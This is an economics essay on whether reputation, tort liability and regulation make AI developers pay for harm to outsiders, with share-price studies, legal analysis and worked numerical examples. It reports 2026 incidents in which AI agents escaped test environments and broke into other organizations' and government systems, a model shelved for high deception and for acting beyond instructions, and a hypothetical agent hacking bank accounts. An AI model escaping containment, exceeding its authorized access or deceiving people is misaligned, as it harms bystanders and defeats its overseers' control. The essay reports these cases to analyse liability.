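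A profit margin 7.6 points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. It grew larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines in her sample, with no clear effect for the largest. She suggested that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines may find it easier to raise money.

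This supports the argument that thin margins can weaken safety, but it isn't direct evidence about competition. The obvious test of competition is the deregulation of 1978, which let American airlines set their own fares and routes. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterward. She warned that this result was not an argument for or against deregulation, since that would depend on how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines had been too careful or not careful enough before it.

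A later study by Peter Madsen, reported by BYU News, complicates the link with profits. He followed 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The riskiest airlines were those close to their goal, where a small saving might decide whether they reached it. If that is right, pressure from rivals could make an airline more or less safe, depending on how far from the goal that pressure pushed its profits.

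This question is also hard to study when accidents are rare. An average airline in Rose's sample had a fatal accident about once every six years, so she relied mainly on all accidents, including the many that killed nobody. Even with 30 years of records, she could not tell with confidence whether small and large airlines differed. Nobody can use this method on a disaster that has never happened, such as a pandemic started with the help of an AI model.

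## Does a bad reputation make firms pay for harm to outsiders?

Reputation can make a firm pay for harm without a court or a tax office, because the people who deal with the firm punish it themselves. After a scandal, customers leave or want a discount, lenders charge more interest, suppliers want payment in advance, and good staff take jobs elsewhere. Most of them do this to protect themselves. When people stopped buying Tylenol in 1982, after seven people had died from poisoned capsules, they were afraid of being poisoned too, and would have stopped even if they cared nothing for the victims.

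When an accident hurts only strangers, that motive mostly disappears, as it does for customers of the pizza parlour with reckless drivers. Lenders also have little to fear unless the fines are enormous. Some people will still refuse to work for or buy from a company they find disgraceful. Others may treat the accident as a warning, reasoning that a firm careless with strangers is probably careless with everyone. Share prices give a rough measure of how much these reactions cost a firm, which is otherwise hard to guess.

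### What share prices show

Researchers work out how much market value a firm lost when the bad news came out, beyond what movements in the whole market would predict. Then they subtract the fines and damages the firm has to pay. The remainder is the reputational loss, roughly investors' estimate of the profits the firm will lose because people will deal with it on worse terms.

Suppose a firm is worth £10 billion and its shares fall by 3% on a day when the market is flat, so shareholders lose £300 million. If the regulator has fined the firm £40 million and ordered it to pay £60 million in compensation, the reputational loss is the remaining £200 million. Subtracting the fine and compensation avoids counting them as damage to the firm's reputation.

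*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this approach to environmental violations, which mostly harm outsiders. It covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when the authorities announced formal charges. The researchers also knew the fines for 148 of the events.

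The drop in value was about as large as the legal penalties, and it was larger where the penalties were larger. Polluters therefore paid almost entirely because of the law, not because of damage to their reputations. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reran the analysis and confirmed the result. It then repeated the analysis on more recent cases, where share prices fell by less and the reputational loss was again too small, on average, to distinguish from zero. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check is not fully independent.

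Those studies have no comparison group of wronged customers. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) has one, drawn from British firms that financial regulators punished between 2001 and January 2011. Britain suited the method unusually well because its regulators at the time normally kept quiet until a case was over, then announced the misconduct and the payment together, and private lawsuits rarely followed. In the United States, news of a case can come out over years, which makes it hard to tell what investors learned on which day.

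Of 341 cases, Armour and colleagues kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had a clean announcement. In 26 of them the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products or publishing important news late. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering. Their 2015 working paper, which uses the same 40 cases, breaks down the losses as a percentage of each firm's value:

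| | Customers or investors wronged (26 cases) | Outsiders wronged (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price, beyond the market's | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

Firms that wronged customers or investors lost about seven times as much through reputation as the regulator made them pay. The study detected no such loss for firms that wronged outsiders, although their fines were slightly larger relative to their size. Those firms showed a small gain, but it was well within the range of chance.

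A firm that has to stop mis-selling loses the profits from it, which could explain the fall in its share price without any damage to its reputation. To check, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that had clearly been profitable with misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' data, and found no significant difference in how much share prices fell.

The result for outsiders is weaker than the table suggests. With only 14 cases, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest loss. Half of the cases were failures to report share trades properly, which rarely make the news. The study therefore doesn't show how investors would treat a firm whose carelessness had killed several hundred bystanders. The pollution studies come closer to that case, and their results point the same way.

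*Reputational Risk* (2026) found that American listed firms with more environmental reputation risk were also more prone to sudden share price crashes between 2007 and 2021. This is still compatible with a small reputational loss, because a crash also reflects whatever investors expect the firm to pay in fines and clean-up costs.

In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs to outsiders. The arithmetic is simple. If a wrong does £100 million of harm and the firm loses £60 million through its reputation, a payment of £40 million brings its internalized share to 1. If the victims are outsiders and reputation costs the firm nothing, the payment has to be the full £100 million. (None of these studies measured the harm itself, so they can't say what the internalized share actually was.)

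### When the whole industry takes the blame

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the regulator tightened its rules for nuclear plants across the country and licensed no new reactor for construction until 2012. The accident was not the only cause of that gap, since orders for reactors had already been falling for several years. But the damage to nuclear power's reputation also hurt utilities that had nothing to do with Three Mile Island.

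This weakens the incentive to take care. In the first section's example, an accident does $10 billion of harm. Suppose it also reduces the industry's value by $5 billion. If the firm that caused the accident bears that whole loss and pays nothing else, s is 0.5, so the firm spends $161 million on care and leaves a 2% risk of an accident. If five equal firms lose $1 billion each, s is only 0.1 for the firm that caused the accident, so it spends nothing on care and leaves a 10% risk.

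The five firms together still stand to lose $5 billion, so they would gain by holding one another to a higher standard. American utilities did something like this later in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. But firms in such an arrangement aim to prevent only the industry's own losses, which in this example are half the harm.

If buyers can tell careful firms from careless ones, they move to a careful rival, and the careless firm may lose more than the industry as a whole does. Much depends on whether people blame the company or the technology. After an AI disaster, many would probably blame AI in general, especially if they could not name the company that made the model.

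### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). By the end of the month, it had disclosed similar incidents at three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

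Investors do not seem to have held this against Anthropic for long. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the price rose on the first day of trading. Krudy quoted two investors who urged caution, but neither mentioned the incidents. One worried about competition and the size of the market, and the other thought better moments to buy would come later.

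The incidents may still have cost Anthropic money. Its shares were not trading on an exchange in July, so nobody can measure how the news affected their price that day. A reputational loss of 2.31%, the British average when firms wrong customers or investors, would have come to about $22 billion. A loss of that size would be easy to miss because the company's value rose by more than $500 billion over six months.

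The British evidence is less conclusive for AI because a small percentage loss can be a large sum for a very valuable company. A 1% loss for a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, more than the entire harm in the $10 billion example. A reputational effect too small for the British study to detect could therefore give a developer plenty of reason to prevent accidents of that size, but it would give much less reason to prevent a disaster that cost trillions.

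The theory would have predicted at least some loss of business. The organizations whose systems the agents entered were bystanders to the tests, but an agent that gets into a stranger's system might do the same to a customer's, so customers had a selfish reason to worry. However, they also had fewer alternatives, since a customer leaving Anthropic for OpenAI would have been moving to a company that had just made much the same admission. The incidents also seem to have done limited damage, whatever the developers might legally have to pay for it.

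Anthropic expects trouble with customers from a different source, its dispute with the Pentagon. In the prospectus it published in October for its share sale, the company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Customers who also sell to the government presumably fear for their own contracts, and reputation usually works through this kind of self-interest.

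The prospectus also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet investors paid more than the expected price. They may not have believed the warning, but even those who did would have had little reason not to invest, just as a worried chatbot subscriber has little reason to cancel.

### Why OpenAI shelved a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

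*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI lost less by cancelling it than that suggests. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026), so customers waited only weeks for an improved model.

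Several motives could explain the decision, and ordinary concern for customers may be enough. If a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, the people who gave it access to their files and accounts are the first to suffer. Similarly, a carmaker that holds back a car with bad brakes protects its buyers and its reputation, and pedestrians benefit too.

Politics probably mattered too. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorization. A government harmed in this way is an unusually powerful outsider, because it can write new rules for the firm responsible. But *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story before OpenAI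 confirmed it, so the company may not have chosen the timing.

Staff may also have pushed for the delay, since Beaumont wrote that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Researchers who are hard to replace can press a firm to protect outsiders even when its customers don't care. Delay was probably less costly than usual that autumn, because other industry leaders were also calling for a slowdown.

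This evidence doesn't distinguish concern for outsiders from concern for customers, because GPT-6.1 Astra's faults threatened both. A better test would be a model that served its users perfectly and endangered only other people, for example by answering questions about dangerous pathogens too readily. The firm would lose sales by holding that model back, without making any particular customer safer, and the evidence from polluters gives little reason to expect reputation alone to make a firm do it.

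## When does the law make an AI developer pay for harm?

A lawsuit lets an injured outsider demand payment directly, whereas reputation works through the choices of customers, staff and investors. In the United States, such suits mostly rest on tort law, which lets people seek compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness or dangerous activity. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Developers could therefore owe damages to strangers even without a law about AI.

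How much liability raises the internalized share depends on how often victims trace the harm to the firm, sue, win and collect. If victims trace half of all accidents to the firm responsible, sue in 80% of those cases, win half of the suits and always collect in full, the firm pays for only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of the harm. In the first section's $10 billion example, a firm with a share of 0.2 spends $69 million on care and leaves a 5% risk of an accident, while a firm that pays for all the harm spends $230 million and leaves a 1% risk.

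### Negligence and strict liability when victims often fail to collect

That calculation assumes strict liability. A negligence rule, which lets careful firms off, holds up better when some victims never collect.

Suppose courts correctly require $230 million of care, but victims collect only half the time. Under strict liability, the firm's expected damages halve at every level of care, so it cuts its spending on care to $161 million. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing if it spends the required $230 million. If it spent less, it would face a total cost of at least $261 million, made up of $161 million in care and $100 million in expected damages, so it spends the $230 million.

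| Share of the harm a liable firm pays | Care and remaining risk under strict liability | Care and remaining risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230 million, 1% | $230 million, 1% |
| 0.5 | $161 million, 2% | $230 million, 1% |
| 0.2 | $69 million, 5% | $69 million, 5% |
| 0.1 | $0, 10% | $0, 10% |

The advantage lasts until the share falls to about 0.37. Below that, breaking the rule is cheaper than obeying it, and the firm takes the same care under both rules.

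However, the table assumes that courts know what reasonable care is. In practice they rely on industry standards and customs, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow them as strong evidence of negligence. If the whole industry spent $69 million on projects like this one and courts accepted that as reasonable, a firm could leave a 5% risk and owe nothing. Competition makes this more likely because it can lower every firm's standards at once. Courts can reject an industry's custom, as an American appeals court did in 1932 when it blamed a tugboat owner for not carrying working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. But it is harder for a judge to assess the value of another month of testing a model than that of a radio.

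Negligence also doesn't limit how many risky models a careful developer releases. If one released five models in a year, each with the example's remaining $100 million of expected harm, it would owe outsiders nothing for the $500 million total. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this problem for AI agents. If reasonable care can't remove the risk that an agent will harm third parties, negligence may be the wrong framework for judging the harm it does.

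American law applies strict liability to explosives and other "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping a pet tiger, an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts look at how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues say frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and the risks might be very large. But courts rarely add activities to this category, and they usually don't apply this rule to makers of dangerous objects after the objects are sold.

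Product liability, the law on defective goods, is stricter than ordinary negligence in some states. American courts have mostly not treated software as a product, except when it is part of a physical one.

Negligence liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. If a developer's researchers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, a plaintiff may later use their report to show a jury that the company knew. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for AI liability. But he calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, partly because society relies on developers to discover the risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure. Both claims can be right,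 because a record helps a firm that acted on what it found and hurts one that released the model anyway. Strict liability mostly avoids the problem, since the firm pays regardless of what it knew.

### Proving what happened

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three imaginary accidents in which an American court might plausibly hold a developer liable:

- Researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.
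- A user asks a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A criminal uses a model that its developer released without proper safeguards to build a worm he couldn't have built otherwise.

The agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 resemble the first case, though they seem to have done much less damage. No user or deploying business shared the blame, so the victims could blame the developer alone. They might still struggle to recover much, because the general duty of care mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, and an organization that pays experts to check its servers after a break-in may have no other kind of loss.

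In most other accidents, victims would have trouble proving the cause. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's. After an engineered pandemic, investigators would have to find the culprit, learn which model the culprit used and show that its answers made a difference. The third imaginary case assumes that the answers made a difference, which may be the hardest step to prove.

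Misuse adds another obstacle, because courts may decide that the criminal's act breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. Courts now tend to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable. That would be hard for developers to argue, since many have published warnings about misuse of their own models. A plaintiff could also cite Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of catastrophic risks. But "foreseeable" is a vague term, and some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings. Each state has its own tort law, so the same accident might cost a developer a great deal in one state and nothing in another.

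Responsibility is also harder to assign when another business has built a service on the developer's model. That business chooses the instructions, the tools and the amount of human supervision, while the developer trained the model and usually knows much more about how it can fail.

Contracts between an AI developer and a company that uses its AI can shift the cost of damages from one to the other. Suppose a delivery company's AI agent does $100 million of harm to strangers, and a court assigns 70% of it to the developer and 30% to the delivery company. If the delivery company has agreed to reimburse the developer for any damages (an indemnity), the developer ends up paying nothing.

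Coase's reasoning suggests that this needn't matter. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the indemnity costs the delivery company $700,000 on average, so it should pay that much less for the model, and the developer still has a reason to make the model safer. But this works only if the delivery company can judge the risk and could pay if the accident happened. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group focused on large-scale risks from technology, includes a finding that frontier developers routinely pass liability to businesses with little ability to test or safeguard the models. If that is right, the price probably won't fall by the full amount, and the developer loses part of its incentive.

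The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, recommends that Congress limit such indemnities and make everyone who is responsible for an AI accident jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full $100 million from either company, which would have to recover the other's share. This would protect victims when the deploying business is too small to pay.

### Liability or regulation: Shavell's four tests

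The main alternative to suing after an accident is a rule that firms must follow beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two using four tests. For AI, some of these tests favor liability and others favor regulation.

The first consideration is whether firms or regulators know more about the risk. If firms do, liability works better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Frontier developers know their own models better than any agency does, which favours liability. But they may not be much better than government biologists or intelligence agencies at judging how likely a model is to cause a pandemic.

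The second test is whether the firm could pay for the harm. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could probably pay for the $10 billion accident, but not for a disaster that killed millions of people. The next section is about damages that a firm cannot pay.

Third, the firm might never be sued. Shavell had in mind harms that are spread thinly over many people, appear only after years or are hard to trace. If a coding agent wiped a hospital's records, the harm would be concentrated, quick to appear and easy to trace, so liability could work well. An AI-assisted pandemic would be easy to notice but perhaps impossible to trace to a developer.

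The last test is administrative cost. Courts spend money mainly when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe firms as well as dangerous ones. That usually favours liability, but the advantage is small for frontier AI because there are only a few developers to inspect and a lawsuit over a complicated model could last for years.

The tests therefore favour liability for moderate, traceable accidents and regulation for the largest disasters, especially those involving misuse. This matches Shavell's view that the law was broadly right to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he showed that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard that binds even firms that expect to escape suit, while liability gives other firms a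 reason to exceed it.

### American law in December 2026

The Trump administration has argued for relying on liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent had said in September that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand.

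Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability law might be too weak for the government to use against harm by AI agents. There are few precedents for who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility.

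This affects incentives as well as victims, because a developer can't weigh a duty that no court has defined and may guess that it is light. The administration also seems not to have trusted liability alone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the administration's AI task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

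Members of Congress have proposed several ways to clarify or extend liability, but none had become law by early December:

- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems and let individuals, states and the federal government sue. The summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee describes its purpose as giving companies a reason to design for safety.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
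- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's clause comes closest to addressing harm to outsiders. Hashim and colleagues, who called the act's liability provisions ambitious, describe a clause that would cover an agent that breaks out of a test and enters a stranger's computers. It may not cover a model that helps a terrorist, because that model would be doing what its user intended, even though the developer never wanted it to. Whether the clause covers the worst disasters could depend on how courts interpret "unintended".

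Other bills would narrow liability. Illinois's SB 3444, filed in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

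The exemption would apply to the accidents that most need deterring. A developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for an accident that caused $900 million of property damage but nothing for one that caused $1.1 billion. Once it had published its documents, liability would give it little reason to spend more on preventing a catastrophe than it needed to avoid recklessness. Its plans might be good, and publishing them would make it embarrassing to ignore them. But instead of owing damages that rise with the harm, the developer would have to meet a requirement that it can satisfy before anyone has tested whether its plans work.

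*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a version with more outside checking. Private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would certify developers who opted in, and certified developers would gain protection from liability when customers misused their models. How safe this would be depends on the certifiers, and the garages in New York's emissions tests show the risk when inspectors compete for the business of the people they inspect.

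The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. It would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer, and would give victims six years from discovering their injury to sue. The bill has no legal force until a state legislature adopts it.

Few American suits so far have tested how courts treat outsiders. Many of the best-known cases against chatbot companies come from the families of users who died. In an exception, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Her son, a ChatGPT user, had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his delusions about her. She was an outsider in the sense used here because he was the user. The case raises the problems of both cause and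 misuse, since a person did the killing and the estate has to show that the chatbot contributed to it.

### Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect without proof of fault. Any injured person can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. The victim still has to show a defect, meaning the product wasn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

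The directive also addresses two of the obstacles that American victims face. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party's act contributed to the harm, although the victim must still show that the product was defective. The manufacturer also can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

The directive also has gaps. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, not companies or public bodies, so the organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 would have had to rely on other law. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. This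 could be a large exception for AI, because even its developers don't fully understand its dangers.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims with fault-based claims by letting courts order the disclosure of information about AI systems and presume causation in some cases where a company had broken AI rules. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and confirmed the withdrawal that October. According to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, claims outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's own law.

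National courts can still hold a developer liable on other grounds. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the content of its AI search summaries, and rejected the defence that users could check the answers. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reported that the court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. That reasoning could help outsiders, such as people who are falsely described in a summary but may never have used the search engine. Holding a developer liable for what a criminal does with its model would go further, because the court's reasoning concerns a company's own published words.

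### Should liability come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one tool. They see liability as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. Lawsuits adapt to new technology case by case, and companies can't capture dozens of courts as easily as one agency. But tort law is slow, since cases can take years or even decades and most settle before a judgment that could guide others. It also relies on each firm's own estimate of the danger, so the firms most eager to release may be the ones that most underestimate it.

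Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability is the tool that addresses the actual problem, which is that developers don't bear the risks they create. Regulators can make firms adopt precautions that already work, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so firms also need a reason to look for new precautions.

In the running example, suppose the firm has already spent $230 million on care, and a further $20 million of research would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would do the research. Under negligence, a firm that already meets the standard gains nothing from the research, and may even help to create a stricter standard for itself.

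Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could suppress useful innovation, because AI also brings benefits that developers can't charge for. Weil answers that governments can subsidize those benefits directly, and that letting firms impose risks on strangers is a poorly targeted subsidy. Weil's answer seems right in principle, although a government might impose the liability and never provide the subsidy.

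The harder disagreement is about disasters too large to compensate. Weil would have courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and would require developers to carry insurance. He admits that extra damages won't work if no smaller accidents come first. The insurance requirement would also stop a developer from deploying a dangerous model unless it could get coverage or had enough capital, which he acknowledges makes it partly a form of regulation. The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Weil's case is strongest for harms like the 2026 break-ins, where the developer is known and can pay. For an AI-assisted pandemic, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, because a developer that expects to avoid being sued has little reason to fear strict liability either.

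Weil also concedes that courts can't make a developer pay for some harms it contributes to through competition. In his example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes an accident. Meta's release contributed to the accident, but no court would plausibly make Meta pay for it.

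## What happens when the harm is larger than the firm can pay?

Victims can collect only what the firm owns, whatever a court awards. If a firm with $2 billion in assets does $10 billion of harm, its owners lose $2 billion and the victims go without the other $8 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm will treat that accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm.

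In the running formula, a firm with assets A that causes a larger harm H has an internalized share of at most A/H. With $2 billion in assets and a $10 billion harm, the share is 0.2, so the firm spends $69 million on care and leaves a 5% risk. If it bore the full harm, it would spend $230 million and leave a 1% risk. The 0.2 share assumes that victims always trace the harm, sue and win. If they succeed only a fifth of the time, as in the previous section's example, the share falls to 0.04 and the firm spends nothing on care.

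The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. In the table, only the size of the accident changes. The firm's assets stay at $2 billion, and the relationship between care and risk stays the same.

| Harm if the accident happens | Highest possible share | Care the firm buys | Care that minimizes society's cost | Expected harm the firm leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 | $69 million | $69 million | $100 million |
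| $10 billion | 0.2 | $69 million | $230 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | 0.02 | $69 million | $461 million | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.002 | $69 million | $691 million | $50 billion |

The owners lose the same $2 billion in every row, so they buy the same amount of care.

Firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also take on too many risky projects. In the $10 billion case, the project costs the firm $169 million ($69 million in care and $100 million in expected damages) but costs society $569 million. Even under strict liability, the firm will therefore go ahead if the project is worth $200 million to it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

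Negligence again works better than strict liability, but as in the previous section, only down to a share of about 0.37, here the share of the harm that the firm can pay. For $10 billion of harm, that means assets of about $3.7 billion, so the firm with $2 billion would still ignore the court's standard of care.

### What the owners stand to lose

Firms usually pay for care with money, which they would lose anyway if they went bankrupt. The economist T. Randolph Beard analysed the effect of this in 1990. Suppose an accident that would bankrupt the firm has a 50% chance of happening. A dollar spent on care then costs the owners only 50 cents on average, because half the time it would have gone to the victims. This can lead a judgment-proof firm to take more care than Shavell's model predicts. Spending on care also has a smaller effect in the other direction, because it leaves the owners with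 less to lose.

Shavell avoided the issue by treating care as effort instead of money, and he thought it made little difference. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that it can matter a good deal, because if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. For rare accidents, though, Shavell seems to be right about the size of the effect. In the running example, the $2 billion firm would spend $71 million on care instead of $69 million and leave a risk of 4.9%.

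Future profits matter more. Suppose the firm also expects profits worth $3 billion today, which it would lose in bankruptcy. Its owners stand to lose $5 billion in total and behave as if the share were 0.5, so they spend $161 million and leave a 2% risk. The victims may still collect only $2 billion, but they are somewhat protected because the owners fear losing the business.

How much the threat of losing future profits protects the public depends on the firm's prospects, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model of firms that can fail through low profits as well as accidents. A developer that expects to close next year unless its next model succeeds has few future profits at stake, so it loses little by rushing. The most valuable AI companies have much more to lose, but much of their value consists of expected profits that a disaster might wipe out before any victim could collect compensation.

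### Moving the danger to a smaller firm

A large firm can also keep most of its assets out of victims' reach by putting its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary or paying an independent contractor to do it. The subsidiary protects its parent because a shareholder, even another company, normally loses no more than the money it invested.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour in American industry. They studied hazards such as workplace chemicals that cause disease many years later, which gives the responsible firm time to shut down. Workers' claims for such diseases became a greater threat to employers in the early 1970s. They linked this change to faster entry of small corporations into risky sectors and concluded that firms were splitting off dangerous tasks to avoid paying damages.

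Their method compares industries, and many other things changed in the 1970s, so small firms may have had other reasons to enter. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared toxic releases across American states as their liability rules changed, suggests instead that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

Later evidence also supports the basic idea. In 1998 the US Supreme Court strengthened some parent companies' protection from liability for their subsidiaries' pollution. Those subsidiaries then released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution, apparently because they invested less in controlling it rather than because they produced more.

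Oil companies can achieve something similar by selling their old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American wells that earn little revenue are especially likely to be sold to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An unplugged well can leak into groundwater, and an owner that has gone out of business can't be made to fix the leak.

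### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

Texas offers the best evidence of what happens when small firms lose this protection. In 2001 it had about 5,300 oil and gas producers, most with revenue below $1 million a year. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that the smallest firms, which together pumped 20% of the state's oil and gas, were responsible for nearly all the wells that owners had abandoned without plugging, 95% of rule violations and 40% of blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure. In 2001 and 2002 the state collected only about a third of the fines it had imposed for oil and gas violations, mostly because the firms had gone out of business with nothing left.

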